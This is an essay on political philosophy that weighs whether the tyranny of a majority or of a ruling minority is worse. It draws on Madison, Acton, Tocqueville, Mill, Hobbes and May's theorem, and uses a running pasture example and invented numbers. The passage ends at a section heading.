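# Tyranny of the Majority and Tyranny of a Minority: Which Is Worse, and How to Guard Against Both

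## What the two tyrannies are and how they differ

The tyranny of the majority is the oppression of a smaller group by a larger one that controls collective decisions. The tyranny of a minority is the oppression of the many by a few people, or by one. Writers on politics have worried about both since ancient Greece, though the phrase "tyranny of the majority" dates only from the 1780s. Suppose 100 people share a pasture and have to decide whether to fence it. If they vote 60 to 40 for the fence, it goes up. Suppose instead that ten people own all the weapons and the other 90 obey them, or that one person commands the other 99.

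The vote is an example of majority rule, where the option backed by more than half of the voters wins. The ten with their weapons and the lone commander are both examples of minority rule, which is any arrangement where fewer than half of the people can impose decisions on the rest. In practice nobody commands 99 people alone. The commander needs guards and clerks who go along with him, so the ruling group, meaning the people whose agreement is enough to bind everyone to a decision, is usually larger than one person.

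The unfenced pasture is the status quo, meaning what continues if no proposal passes. The decision threshold is the number of votes needed to change the status quo, here 51. If the threshold rises to 67, the 60 can no longer build their fence, because any 34 people can block it. Those 34 have a veto, the power to keep the status quo against the wishes of the rest. Unlike the ten with the weapons, they cannot order anyone to do anything new, but keeping the status quo can also hurt people if it is already bad.

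None of this is tyranny yet, since a fence is at worst an annoyance. Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) attributes to James Madison, a framer of the United States Constitution, the definition of tyranny as "every severe deprivation of a natural right". People disagree about which rights are natural, so a somewhat wider definition is more useful for comparing rulers: tyranny is the use of collective power to deprive people severely of basic interests or rights when they cannot stop it. If the 60 vote to take the houses of the 40, or to forbid their religion, that is tyranny. If the ten only decide where the fence goes, and decide sensibly, the 90 live under minority rule without tyranny, though their situation may be wrong in other ways.

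### Majority vote and majority group

People use "the majority" in two senses and switch between them without noticing. The term can mean the side with more votes, or the largest ethnic, religious or linguistic group in a country, whether or not anyone has voted.

Suppose 70 of the 100 speak one language and 30 speak another. One of the 70 seizes power, abolishes voting and bans the smaller language. He says he acts for the majority, and perhaps most of the 70 approve. This is still minority rule, because the other 69 could not overrule him if they changed their minds. An outsider also can't learn much from their approval, since people under a dictator have good reasons to hide what they think, and the dictator has helped shape their opinions. Those who cheered may deserve blame, but they did not make the decision, so the ruler's crimes are not evidence against majority voting.

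Elections do not guarantee majority rule, because part of the population may be denied the vote. Under apartheid, white South Africans were never more than about 22 per cent of the population, but they chose the country's governments in elections among themselves. Majority rule within the white electorate was therefore minority rule over the country. The same thing can happen in a community that starts out with votes for all. If 60 members of a community of 100 take the vote away from the other 40, they create a minority government, probably without meaning to, because 31 of the remaining 60 voters can then bind all 100 people.

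Elected governments are harder to classify. A majority of citizens seldom decides a particular question directly, except in a referendum. More often it votes for politicians who have promised to harm a minority, re-elects them after they have done so, or ignores the harm. As long as voters can still remove the government, it makes sense to hold the majority at least partly responsible. But some elected governments dismantle elections gradually, and then there may be no identifiable date when the majority stopped ruling and a minority began to rule in its name.

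### When losing a vote becomes oppression

The 40 who opposed the fence lost the vote, which is an ordinary part of living under majority rule. Saying that the majority tyrannised them makes three claims, any of which could be false: that the treatment was tyrannical, that it fell on the minority and spared the majority, and that the majority acted collectively to bring it about.

The fence example fails the test of severity. The claim about targets fails more often than one might expect, because it is hard to confine oppression to the intended group. A majority that gives the police unlimited powers over a disliked group may find the police using those powers on everybody. It also matters how easily people can move between the groups. People convert, marry into the other group, and get richer or poorer, so an oppressor in one year can be a victim in another. There is far less of this movement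 when the groups are divided by skin colour. Sixty people who dislike the same 40 neighbours act collectively only when they vote for a measure against them, put someone in office to carry it out, or at least help exclude them in daily life.

A person who loses a vote may not be one of those it hurts, even when the treatment is harsh. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) separates the "decisional" minority, the people who voted against a measure, from the "topical" minority, the people whose rights are at stake in it. A Christian who votes against closing the mosques and loses belongs only to the decisional minority. To show that the vote tyrannised her, she would have to show that the decision was wrong about somebody's rights and that those rights were hers. Waldron reserves the term "tyranny of the majority" for cases in which the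 two minorities are the same people, as when white legislators vote to keep the privileges of whites and black legislators vote against them and lose.

Waldron thinks this rarely happens where citizens take rights seriously. He points out that men and women are on both sides of the abortion debate, as are black and white Americans on affirmative action. These examples are fair, but they do not show how often opinion follows group membership in a society where one group cares little about another's rights, and Waldron says his argument does not cover such a society. The distinction is useful even to a reader who doubts his optimism, because it lets us check for tyranny by looking at who voted which way and whose rights were at stake.

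Waldron also holds that an unjust decision is a little less tyrannical when a majority makes it, because the procedure at least let everyone take part as an equal. That may be true, but a family that loses its house loses just as much when a majority voted to take it.

### Five measures of comparison

Which tyranny is worse depends on at least five things: how badly each victim suffers, how many victims there are, how likely the oppression is to begin, how long it lasts, and how likely the victims are to escape it.

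Majority rule limits the number of possible victims. If all 100 people vote and there is no tie, at most 49 can lose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that majority rule keeps the number of losing voters as small as possible. The ten can oppress 90 people and the lone commander 99. These are maximums, and actual rulers may oppress far fewer people. A dictator who jails three critics and leaves everyone else alone has fewer direct victims than 60 voters who seize the property of the other 40.

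The Madisonian theory in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* includes the hypothesis that any individual or group will tyrannise over others unless some external check restrains it. If that is right, the likelihood of tyranny depends less on the size of the ruling group than on the checks on it. The hypothesis is a strong one, however, since it allows for no ruler who holds back out of conscience.

A tyranny tends to be shorter for people who can leave it or vote it away. The 40 would become a majority of 51 if they won eleven converts from the 60. The 90 already have a majority, and persuading each other would not take the weapons from the ten. But the 40 may never win eleven converts if the 60 share a religion or an ancestry that the 40 lack. To escape, the 40 would then have to emigrate or change who they are, just as the 90 would have to flee or revolt.

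A ruling group can be worse on one of these measures and better on another. The following numbers are invented, and using them assumes that harm can be added up, which is open to dispute.

| | The 60 over the 40 | The ten over the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that oppression begins | 10% | 50% |
| Victims | 40 | 90 |
| Harm to each victim per year | 10 units | 2 units |
| Years it lasts | 20 | 10 |
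| Expected total harm | 800 units | 900 units |

The expected total is the product of the four rows above it, and by that measure the ten are slightly worse. If the oppression has already begun, the probabilities of 10 and 50 per cent no longer apply, and the majority of 60 does 8,000 units of harm while the ten do 1,800. The gap is proportionally wider for each victim, who suffers 200 units over the whole period under the majority and 20 under the ten. If 30 of the 90 can escape across the border on the first day, the expected harm from the ten falls from 900 to 600, and the majority becomes the greater danger on every total. So two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which tyranny is worse, because one wants to reduce the expected total and the other wants to protect whoever would suffer most. They can also agree on what matters but disagree about the facts, and evidence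 can help with that kind of disagreement.

### May's theorem

There is also an argument for majority rule that does not look at outcomes at all. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when there are exactly two options, majority rule is the only procedure that meets a short list of conditions. The procedure must give an answer whatever the votes are, and it must also satisfy these:

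- It treats voters equally. If two people swap ballots, the result stays the same. (The technical name is anonymity.)
- It treats options equally. If everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too. (Neutrality.)
- It responds to changes of mind. If an option is winning or tied and some voters switch to it, it wins outright. (Positive responsiveness.)

Majority rule clearly meets these conditions, and it is the only rule that does. The proof, which follows the sketch in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023), can be shown with the 100 people. The first case is a 50–50 split. If everyone reverses their vote, equal treatment of options requires the result to reverse. But the new votes are the old ones with the names moved around, so equal treatment of voters requires the result to stay the same, and only a tie satisfies both requirements.

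Now suppose that 60 people want the fence and 40 oppose it, and that a procedure lets the 40 win or tie. Because the procedure treats all people alike and both options alike, it must let any side of 40 win or tie against any side of 60. If 20 of the fence's supporters change their minds, the opponents, who were already winning or tied, gain 20 votes, so by responsiveness they now win outright. But the fence now has 40 supporters against 60 opponents, so its supporters should win or tie. This is a contradiction, so the original 60 must win.

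Each rival procedure therefore fails at least one condition. Rule by the ten with the weapons, or by the lone commander, does not treat voters equally. A threshold of 67 treats voters equally but favours the status quo. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that this bias needs a justification and may well have one. A rule that gives victory to the option with fewer votes treats both voters and options equally, and fails only the responsiveness condition.

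Someone who fears majorities can accept the whole proof. Its conditions concern how votes turn into results, and the 60 can meet all of them while voting to expel the 40. The theorem also counts only which option each person prefers, not how much it matters to them, and it covers only two options. Suppose a third of the community ranks fencing the pasture first, ploughing it second and leaving it open third; another third ranks ploughing first, leaving it open second and fencing third; and the last third ranks leaving it open first, fencing second and ploughing third. Then two thirds prefer fencing to ploughing, two thirds prefer ploughing to leaving it open, and two thirds prefer leaving it open to fencing. The majority has no consistent preference among the three, and whoever decides the order of the votes can strongly influence the outcome.

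A voting system can also fail May's condition of equal treatment without giving any voter a special role. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with nine voters, numbered in order across three districts of three. Each district elects a representative by majority, and the three representatives decide by majority. Voters 1 to 5 support policy A, voters 6 to 9 support policy B, and A wins two districts. If voters 5 and 9 exchange opinions, the count is still five to four for A, but B now wins two districts and the decision. The system therefore fails May's condition, even though any voter could trade places with any other by relabelling people within a district or relabelling whole districts.

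If 100 people are split into ten districts of ten, 36 of them can defeat the other 64 by casting six votes in each of six districts. As districts become larger and more numerous, the share needed falls towards a quarter. Bartholdi and colleagues construct a rule that lets an even smaller group win. Everyone sits on one "row" committee and one "column" committee, and any full row and full column that agree unanimously decide the outcome. In a ten-by-ten grid, that takes 19 people. The researchers also prove that if every voter has the same role, a group smaller than the square root of the population, here ten, can never decide alone. If the rule must also treat every pair of voters alike, then for most large populations majority rule is again the only one that treats options equally and responds when voters change their minds.

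District systems like this are common; France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States all use versions of them. By the definition given earlier, they allow minority rule, even without a dictator or miscounted ballots, on any question where the smaller side has more voters in most districts.

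## The case that a tyrannical majority is worse

In a lecture of 1877 the historian Lord Acton gave a reason for fearing majorities more than minorities that does not depend on how cruel either of them is. Acton, in *The History of Freedom in Antiquity*, accepted that oppression by a minority is bad, but he thought oppression by a majority worse because its victims have no way out. He took only a few sentences over it. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

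1. A ruling minority has fewer people than it oppresses.
2. The masses therefore hold a reserve of power, and if they use it the minority can seldom resist.
3. When a majority is the oppressor, that reserve is already on the oppressor's side, so the victims cannot win by force.
4. They cannot appeal to anyone either, if the majority recognises no authority above itself. In Athens, Acton's example, the poorest and largest class of citizens made the laws, judged the cases and did part of the governing, and the fashionable philosophy taught that the lawgiver stood above the law.
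5. The victims are left with "no appeal, no redemption, no refuge but treason".

Suppose the ten with the weapons treat the other 90 as badly as the 60 voters treat the 40. Acton would still say that the 40 were worse off, because the 90 might one day overpower the ten. His claim is about how long oppression lasts and how likely people are to escape it. He did not think majorities had worse characters. He blamed the Athenians' misconduct on unlimited power, which he thought corrupted kings in the same way. He did not want a minority in charge either. In his inaugural lecture on the study of history, reprinted in *Essays on Freedom and Power* (1955), he counted the security of weaker groups among the signs of a free society.

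One weakness in Acton's argument is that it moves from a majority to the will of "an entire people". If the majority is 60 people out of 100, the other 40 can resist effectively, particularly if they are richer or better armed, and a majority of 51 against 49 has almost no advantage in numbers. The argument is much more convincing when five people face 95.

### Whether the masses rise

The masses can overpower a ruling minority only if enough of them act at once. Each of the 90 would rather somebody else went first, and the ten may need to punish only the first few who move. Acton's argument therefore depends heavily on its "if", and his own account of Rome suggests that the masses can take a very long time.

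The Roman plebeians paid taxes and served in the army without pay, but had no share in governing the city. By Acton's reckoning, they needed more than two centuries to win political equality from the aristocracy. Later, an aristocracy of about 2,000 wealthy men divided the state's enormous lands among themselves. Reformers tried for 22 years to get some of that land for the poor, and failed. The poor then brought down the ruling minority by backing Julius Caesar, who turned the republic into a monarchy. People in many Greek cities had likewise escaped their aristocrats by supporting usurpers.

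The Athenian majority, by contrast, held absolute power for about 25 years by Acton's account, and then restrained itself. The hostile parties made peace and declared an amnesty, and the Athenians drew up a code of law that the assembly could not override. By these figures, the oppression by a minority lasted at least eight times as long. Two cases cannot settle the question, especially since Acton chose them to illustrate something else, and the Athenians changed course only after a ruinous war. Still, they show that a majority can change its mind and end its own oppression, a way out that Acton's list omits.

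Athens also offers a better example of a successful rising than any in the lecture. Thirty oligarchs, known as the Thirty, took power there with Sparta's backing in 404 BC, and democratic exiles overthrew them within about a year.

### Whether a majority ruled Athens

Athens, which Acton treats as the classic case of a majority with unlimited power, must have been ruled by a minority, as South Africa was under apartheid. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote, and women alone were presumably about half of the adults. Acton also reports that Pericles restricted citizenship to people of pure Athenian descent, which cut the poorer class to 14,000 citizens, about as many as in the higher ranks.

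Only some of the Athenian crimes on Acton's list were cases of citizens oppressing fellow citizens. The Athenians ran a war by public debate and lost it, which is incompetence. They treated their subject cities so unjustly that they lost their empire, but the people of those cities had no vote in the Athenian assembly, so this was a minority oppressing outsiders. Citizens did act against fellow citizens when they executed unsuccessful commanders, plundered the rich and put Socrates to death. The rich conspired with the enemy, which is presumably the treason Acton had in mind. A jury condemned Socrates in 399 BC, four years after the amnesty and under the reformed constitution that Acton admired. His death is therefore poor evidence about the years of unlimited power, though it suggests that the later self-restraint had limits.

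The remaining evidence is decent support for the claim that a voting majority will oppress people it can outvote. It does not show that those people fared worse than the slaves, who lived under the same citizens and had no vote.

### Whether a majority has more victims

Edmund Burke, the British politician who attacked the French Revolution in 1790, wrote that where divisions are strong, a democratic majority can oppress far more people than a single ruler is ever likely to, and with "much greater fury". The passage is reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Edmund Burke on how the Majority Oppresses the Minority*. Acton's argument does not depend on this claim about how many people suffer and how badly.

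Burke was comparing what rulers are likely to do. A lone commander could oppress more people than any majority could, but a king may have no quarrel with most of his subjects. If 60 people hate their 40 neighbours, they have a motive to oppress all 40.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *De Cive* (1642) that even under a ruler like Nero, only people the ruler knows, such as courtiers and high officials, suffer undeservedly, and anyone who lives privately is safe. A popular assembly, he argued, can contain as many Neros as it has orators who know how to flatter the people. Each orator has private enemies, and the orators overlook one another's crimes because they expect the same favour later. Hobbes added that an assembly costs more than a king, who has only one set of relatives and favourites to enrich, because every powerful speaker has such a set and new speakers keep appearing.

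Hobbes understates the danger from a king because he does not count people punished for insulting or defying the king. He says they deserve it. A retired life is therefore safe only if it is also silent, and silence does not protect a person whose religion the king has banned. Hobbes's king also seems safer because he does not know most of his subjects exist. A ruler with a large police force and a file on every household can reach people who never came near the court.

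It is also not obvious that Hobbes is describing a majority. If a handful of orators can get the assembly to kill whomever they dislike, a few people are choosing the victims, even though the majority votes for the killings. The same doubt applies to the French Revolution. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), blamed its worst acts on "a usurping few". Burke himself complained that the new Assembly's proposed electoral rules would exclude men too poor to pay a small tax. If Mill was right, the Revolution's worst acts are examples of minority tyranny.

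### A majority that holds every office

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who had travelled in the United States, asked where an American wronged by the majority could go for help. In *Unlimited Power of the Majority in the United States, and Its Consequences*, a chapter of *Democracy in America* (1835), he answered that public opinion was the majority's opinion, and that the legislature obeyed the majority, which elected it for very short terms and often tied its members to specific promises. The majority also appointed the executive and made up the police, the militia and the juries. In some states it elected the judges, and in all of them the legislature could change judges' pay every year. His answer adds detail to Acton's claim that there is no appeal.

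Tocqueville's first example was a Baltimore newspaper that opposed the War of 1812, which was popular in the city. A mob smashed the presses and attacked the editors' house, and the militia ignored the order to turn out. The authorities put the editors in prison to protect them, but the mob broke in that night, killed one editor and left the others for dead. A jury later acquitted the attackers. His second example was Pennsylvania, where free black men paid taxes and had the legal right to vote, but he saw none at the polls. A local man told him that they stayed away for fear of violence, and that magistrates could not protect them against the prejudices of the majority.

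Nobody counted how many people in Baltimore approved of the killing, so the claim that the majority was responsible is partly inferred from what the militiamen and jurors did. Pennsylvania is the more troubling example, because the law supported the victims and still made no difference.

Tocqueville did not think tyranny was common in America at the time, only that there was no reliable safeguard against it, and he was writing about the state governments, not the federal one. He also thought that a democracy would run hardly any risk of tyranny if it had an independent judiciary, an executive with some authority of its own and a legislature that did not follow every passion of the voters. So his complaint was against a majority that controls every office, and he said he would distrust a king or an aristocracy with the same power.

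### Whether a majority holds together

Tocqueville compares a majority to one person facing another, the minority, and argues that people do not become fairer by joining forces. The comparison holds for motives, but majorities, unlike a single person, split into factions.

Hobbes described how the losers of a close vote meet privately, plan who will speak and in what order, and arrive early at the next sitting. If enough of the winners have stayed at home, the losers reverse the decision. Hobbes thought this a serious fault, because the laws then change with attendance, and because a faction with few votes but plenty of power may start a civil war. However, the next sitting also gives people harmed by the first vote a chance to undo it.

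Money makes majorities especially easy to break. Suppose the 60 propose to take 400 coins from the 40 and share them equally, which gives each of the 60 fewer than seven. The 40 can offer eleven of them ten coins each to change sides. That costs 110 coins, saves the other 290 and produces a majority of 51. The remaining 49 can then make offers of their own, so nobody's property is very secure, but nobody is a permanent victim either. (James Madison hoped that a large republic would contain too many interests for an oppressive majority to form easily.)

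The trick fails when the 60 care more about religion or ancestry than about coins. Tocqueville saw that some minorities can never win the majority over. His example was an aristocracy, which would have to give up its privileges to do so. He thought the United States had no such permanent division because its colonists had started out as equals, but the black Pennsylvanians in his own footnote show he was wrong. They could hardly have bought or argued their way into a majority that despised them for their colour. Acton's argument is strongest for groups like theirs, which are outnumbered, easy to identify and unable to change sides.

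### Tyranny through opinion

A majority can also oppress people without passing a law. Tocqueville thought that a king could control only what people did, while a majority could also control what they wanted. He wrote that an American writer who offended the public did not risk execution, but lost any prospect of office. His critics attacked him loudly, and the people who agreed with him kept quiet and distanced themselves, until he gave up. Mill called this social tyranny. He wrote that its penalties are usually milder than the law's, but that it "leaves fewer means of escape" because it reaches into the details of everyday life.

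A ruling minority finds this harder, partly because of numbers. If ten people shun the other 90, the 90 can still trade with, marry and talk to one another, but if 99 people shun one, he has nobody. For the same reason, 40 people whom the other 60 shun are much better off than a lone dissenter. Tocqueville added that someone who defies an absolute king often has the people on his side, and that in a freer monarchy he can turn to the king, the aristocracy or the public for protection, depending on whom he has offended. The satirist La Bruyère lived in Louis XIV's palace while he wrote about the faults of the great. The Inquisition never managed to keep irreligious books out of Spain, whereas Tocqueville claimed that in America nobody even wanted to publish them.

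Tocqueville overstated the majority's power over opinion. He thought America's lack of great writers showed that it had no freedom of opinion, but within twenty years Thoreau had published *Walden* and Melville *Moby-Dick*. Mill's *On Liberty* also contains evidence that a minority can control opinion. Wherever one class is dominant, Mill wrote, much of the country's morality comes from that class's interests. His examples were the Spartans and their serfs, planters and slaves, and princes and subjects. He thought people who deferred to their rulers' dislikes could come to share them sincerely enough to burn heretics. So a ruling minority of ten could get the other 90 to police one another if it first persuaded enough of them, perhaps through schools and churches.

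The majority behind social tyranny may not exist. Some Americans told Tocqueville, a passing foreigner, things they would not say in public. If 30 people out of 100 are loud and the other 70 each believe everyone else agrees with the 30, a minority is setting the rules. Mill allowed for this when he wrote of "those who succeed in making themselves accepted as the majority". That kind of tyranny might collapse quickly once people found out what their neighbours really thought.

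It is also unclear whether disapproval is severe enough to count as tyranny. Losing friends or an election usually isn't, but losing one's livelihood might be, and the black Pennsylvanians who risked a beating if they tried to vote certainly faced more than disapproval. Mill thought that opinion weighed more heavily in the England of his day, and the law less heavily, than in most of Europe, because the English still saw the government as separate from themselves and resented its interference. He expected that once the majority came to see the government's power as its own, the law would threaten individual liberty as much as public opinion already did.

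## The case that a ruling minority is worse

Acton ranked the tyrannical majority as the worst, which reverses a much older ranking. In Plato's *Statesman*, a philosopher from Elea sorts governments by whether one person, a few or many rule, and by whether they keep to the law. Among lawful governments, he thinks monarchy is the best to live under and democracy the worst. Among lawless ones, he thinks a lone ruler is the most oppressive and the many are the easiest to live under. Rule by a few comes in the middle both times. He argues that democracy divides power among so many people that it is too weak to do great good or great harm.

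Plato claims only that the many are less capable, not that they are kinder. Yet in 427 BC the Athenian assembly was capable of ordering the death of every man in Mytilene, a subject city that had rebelled. It reversed the order the next day, and a second ship arrived just in time to stop the killing. Eleven years later the Athenians did kill the men of Melos. A modern majority also has a permanent civil service, a police force and an army, which can work as quickly for voters as for a king.

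In Book IV of the *Politics*, Aristotle ranked the bad governments in the same order as Plato, but for a different reason. He called a constitution corrupt when the rulers govern for their own benefit. He thought rule by a truly outstanding king would be the best constitution, so its corrupt form, tyranny, must be the worst. Oligarchy, where the rich few govern for themselves, is next worst, and democracy, where the poor do the same, is the most tolerable. This argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that kings were ever the best rulers. His definition of corruption suggests a better one, which he did not make. If all three kinds of ruler serve only themselves, a democracy at least serves more people. Aristotle did not admire democracies, and he compared one whose assembly overrides the law to a tyrant surrounded by flatterers.

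The Dutch philosopher Benedict Spinoza argued in the *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670) that people have less reason to fear absurd commands in a democracy, because most members of a large assembly will hardly ever agree on the same absurdity. This is plausible when people make their mistakes separately, but a panic or a popular speaker can mislead them all at once. Oppression also need not be absurd. If 60 people vote to take the houses of the other 40, they act knowingly and gain from it.

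### Madison on factions

People who distrust majorities often quote Madison's *The Federalist 10*, a 1787 newspaper essay supporting the proposed United States Constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the lasting interests of the community. He thought the only ways to prevent factions were to abolish liberty or to give everybody the same opinions and interests, and the second is impossible. Legislators therefore end up judging their own cases. When they vote on a law about private debts, the creditors and debtors among them are deciding their own dispute, and the larger side will probably win.

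In a letter to Thomas Jefferson that October, Madison pointed out that nobody would let two people decide the rights of a third whom they hated or could profit from harming. He then asked whether two thousand people would be less likely to oppress one thousand.

Madison said little about minority factions in Federalist No. 10 because the majority can vote them down. They may obstruct the government or cause disorder, he wrote, but they cannot carry out their violence under cover of the constitution, as a majority faction can. He assumed that the majority already had the vote and asked what danger remained, so he was not ranking majority rule below minority rule. His assumption fails if ten people in a hundred own all the weapons, because they can ignore how the other 90 would vote.

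Madison's remedy for majority factions was a large republic. A larger country has more groups, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anybody. If it does, its members will find it harder to discover how many they are and to act together. He added that people with a dishonourable plan trust each other less when the plan needs more of them. A religious sect might take over one state, but the variety of sects elsewhere would keep it from controlling the national government.

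This remedy works much less well when one division runs through the whole country. In *James Madison and the Legitimacy of Majority Factions*, Weiner (2013) quotes Madison's alarm that the dispute over admitting Missouri as a slave state might produce parties divided by geography. The Missouri Compromise of 1820 admitted the state but banned slavery from most of the remaining Louisiana territory. Madison seems to have thought that the ban violated southern slaveholders' property rights, but he held that the Constitution gave them no remedy except persuasion. Weiner concludes that Madison believed even a factious majority was entitled to rule. The case is an awkward example of majority oppression, because the slaveholders' grievance was that they could not take their slaves into the territory.

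### The unsent letter of 1833

In 1833 Madison wrote a letter against a new doctrine that majority government is the most oppressive kind. Federman (2017), in *On Madison's Majoritarianism*, reports that Madison never sent the letter and that he was partly answering John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician who wanted each major interest in the country to have a veto. South Carolina had recently claimed a right to annul a federal tariff within its borders.

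In the letter, which appears in *The Writings, vol. 9 (1819-1836)*, Madison grants that majorities abuse power. Majorities in the states had done so before 1787, and he counted their abuses among the main reasons for adopting the Constitution. But he denied that smaller or more uniform communities would escape the problem. Virginia's districts grew different crops and disagreed about who should pay for roads and canals, and the state would soon have manufacturers as well as farmers. Dividing it would reproduce these conflicts in each part. He argued that if people cannot trust a majority where interests conflict, they cannot trust one anywhere.

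The alternative, he wrote, is minority rule. Anyone who prefers it must believe that a ruling minority would feel "less of the bias of interest or the seductions of power". The only ruler impartial between groups and strong enough to restrain all of them would be an absolute monarch with a standing army.

Madison plainly implies that ruling minorities abuse power more, but he does not prove it. He asks his opponents for a reason to think that minorities are less tempted to do so, and if they have none, it follows only that minorities and majorities are equally tempted. He also claims that abuses had been rarer under the federal government than in the earlier states, but he gives no figures, and the claim, if true, would support large republics over small ones. In the letter he also leaves out enslaved people, who had the strongest complaint. The South Carolina politicians who protested against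 rule by a national majority belonged to a ruling minority in their own state, where more than half the population was enslaved by the census of 1830.

Readers disagree about whether Madison changed his mind. Levine, in *James Madison in favor of majority rule*, thinks decades of experience in government moved him towards majority rule, while Federman thinks he held the same view in 1787 and 1833. The essay and the letter are compatible, because in 1787 Madison was asking how to make a republic safer and in 1833 he was asking whether to have one.

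### Lincoln and the majority principle

When Abraham Lincoln gave his First Inaugural Address in March 1861, seven southern states had declared that they were leaving the Union. He argued that unanimity is impossible and that permanent rule by a minority is unacceptable, so a country that rejects the majority principle has only anarchy or despotism left. He added that a minority that secedes rather than accept defeat sets a precedent for its own dissenters to secede from it.

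Lincoln was defending a majority that is restrained by constitutional limits and changes easily when people change their minds. He conceded that if a majority took away a clearly written constitutional right, the minority might be morally justified in a revolution. He assumes that despotism is worse, so his argument will not persuade someone who thinks a despot might treat a hated minority better than its neighbours would.

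Lincoln had also won the presidency with just under 40 per cent of the popular vote. Madison had foreseen such results in his letter, where he noted that a majority under a constitution's rules may be a minority of the people. He thought everyone else must obey that minority as long as the constitution lasted. The real majority could usually restrain the minority through public opinion, he wrote, unless the minority had an army on its side.

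### How many people can lose

Part of the case against ruling minorities is arithmetic, since majority rule keeps the losers of any vote below half. But that limit applies to one decision at a time, and governments make many. In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that most voters can be on the losing side most of the time, even though the majority wins every vote. Five voters and three proposals are enough to show it:

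| Voter | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Times on the losing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| B | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| C | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Result | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | |

Three of the five voters, A, B and C, each lose on two of the three proposals. If each proposal badly harms whoever votes against it, majority rule has harmed most of the community twice. D and E get everything they want, although they could not have passed any proposal by themselves.

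The paradox weakens the argument from numbers but does not refute it. Six of the fifteen votes in the table are on the losing side. A dictator who overruled the other four people each time would produce twelve losses. Majority rule therefore still keeps the total number of losses below half, but those losses can still fall on half or more of the people.

The mathematician Carl Wagner showed in 1983 that Anscombe's result, in which more than half of the people lose more than half of the time, cannot happen if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the voters. The result requires more than a quarter of all votes cast to be on the losing side. The danger is therefore greatest when votes are close and the losers keep changing.

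### How many people have to agree

A ruling minority also needs fewer people to consent to a cruel measure. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in a community of 100 decides independently whether to support it. A lone commander needs only his own approval, a ruling group of ten needs six members to agree, and the whole community needs 51.

| Chance that each person approves | One ruler | Six of ten | 51 of 100 |
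|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 5% | About 0.001% |
| 60% | 60% | 63% | 97% |

A larger ruling group is far safer for the people at risk if most people would refuse to harm them, which is what Spinoza was counting on. If most would agree to the harm, a larger ruling group is more dangerous, and the victims' best hope is a single ruler who happens to disagree with his subjects.

People do not decide independently either. Madison thought that distrust among partners makes a large conspiracy difficult, but also that moral and religious scruples weaken as more people act together, which is when those scruples are most needed. I expect distrust to matter most when people know their plan is shameful. If the 60 sincerely believe that the 40 deserve to lose their houses, they have no reason to hide their intentions from one another.

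### Holding down a larger population

Whatever its aims, a ruling minority has to control people who outnumber it. Vermeule, in *The Force of Majority Rule*, discusses the opposite case, in which numbers make force unnecessary. He starts from the English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen, who wrote in 1873 that parliamentary government lets people settle a contest by counting heads instead of breaking them. In Stephen's view, the losers of a vote give way because they have learned that they are outnumbered and would probably lose a fight, so the majority gets what it wants with less effort.

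Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, turned this into a test of good government. He reasoned that if the dominant power in a society will get its way whatever happens, the government should let it do so with as little harm as possible. Vermeule applies the idea to Britain's Reform Act of 1867. After a huge demonstration in Hyde Park, Parliament gave many more men the vote because those who held power expected to lose it by force if they refused to share it.

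Vermeule's discussion suggests an argument that minority rule is more oppressive, though he does not draw that conclusion himself. The 60 can let the 40 vote, meet and publish, because an honest count only confirms that the 60 are stronger. The ten cannot allow this, because an election or a large public meeting would show the 90 how strong they are. That strength is the reserve of power that gave Acton hope for the victims of a minority, but it also gives the ten a reason to be harsh. To stay in power, they may have to ban opposition, open people's mail and punish the first people who protest, even if they wanted only control of the pasture.

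How harsh a ruling minority needs to be depends on how likely the 90 are to revolt. Vermeule notes that minority rule has been normal for most of history, since minorities may be richer, better armed or better organised, and the majority may find it hard to rise all at once. A minority secure in those advantages can rule mildly. An insecure one may choose concessions over repression, as Parliament did in 1867, or limit taxes to give people less reason to revolt.

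A majority may also be oppressive without using much visible violence. On Stephen's account, the 40 submit partly because they fear what the 60 could do to them, and frightened people may keep quiet about being oppressed. The argument from coercion is therefore strongest for police, censorship and political prisoners, and weaker for mass killing, which has to be judged from the historical record.

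### Wiser rulers

Defenders of minority rule can reply that a small elite may be wiser than the majority or better able to restrain itself. Plato set government by a ruler with real knowledge apart from the six other forms, as far above them as a god is above men. Solon is a good historical example. The Athenians gave him exceptional powers in the sixth century BC, and he freed citizens enslaved for debt, cancelled debts and then gave up his position. Weiner notes that Madison, in another Federalist essay, was puzzled that the Greeks thought one man safer than an elected assembly.

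Madison answered the general claim by writing that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". In Athens, Peisistratus made himself tyrant within a few decades of Solon's reforms. Madison added that even enlightened statesmen must consider indirect and distant consequences to serve the whole community, and that these rarely outweigh what a party can gain at once.

In another essay that Weiner quotes, Madison argued that a ruler independent of society may side with the majority against the minority, or turn on both. For example, Henry IV protected French Protestants from the Catholic majority with the Edict of Nantes in 1598, but his grandson Louis XIV revoked it in 1685, and much of Catholic France applauded.

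Madison thought some people had better judgment than others, and he hoped that voters would elect representatives wiser than themselves. He also warned that corrupt or prejudiced men might win elections and betray the voters. Voters can dismiss such representatives, whereas French Protestants in 1685 could only convert, hide or leave the country illegally.

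## The case for vetoes and rights against any ruler

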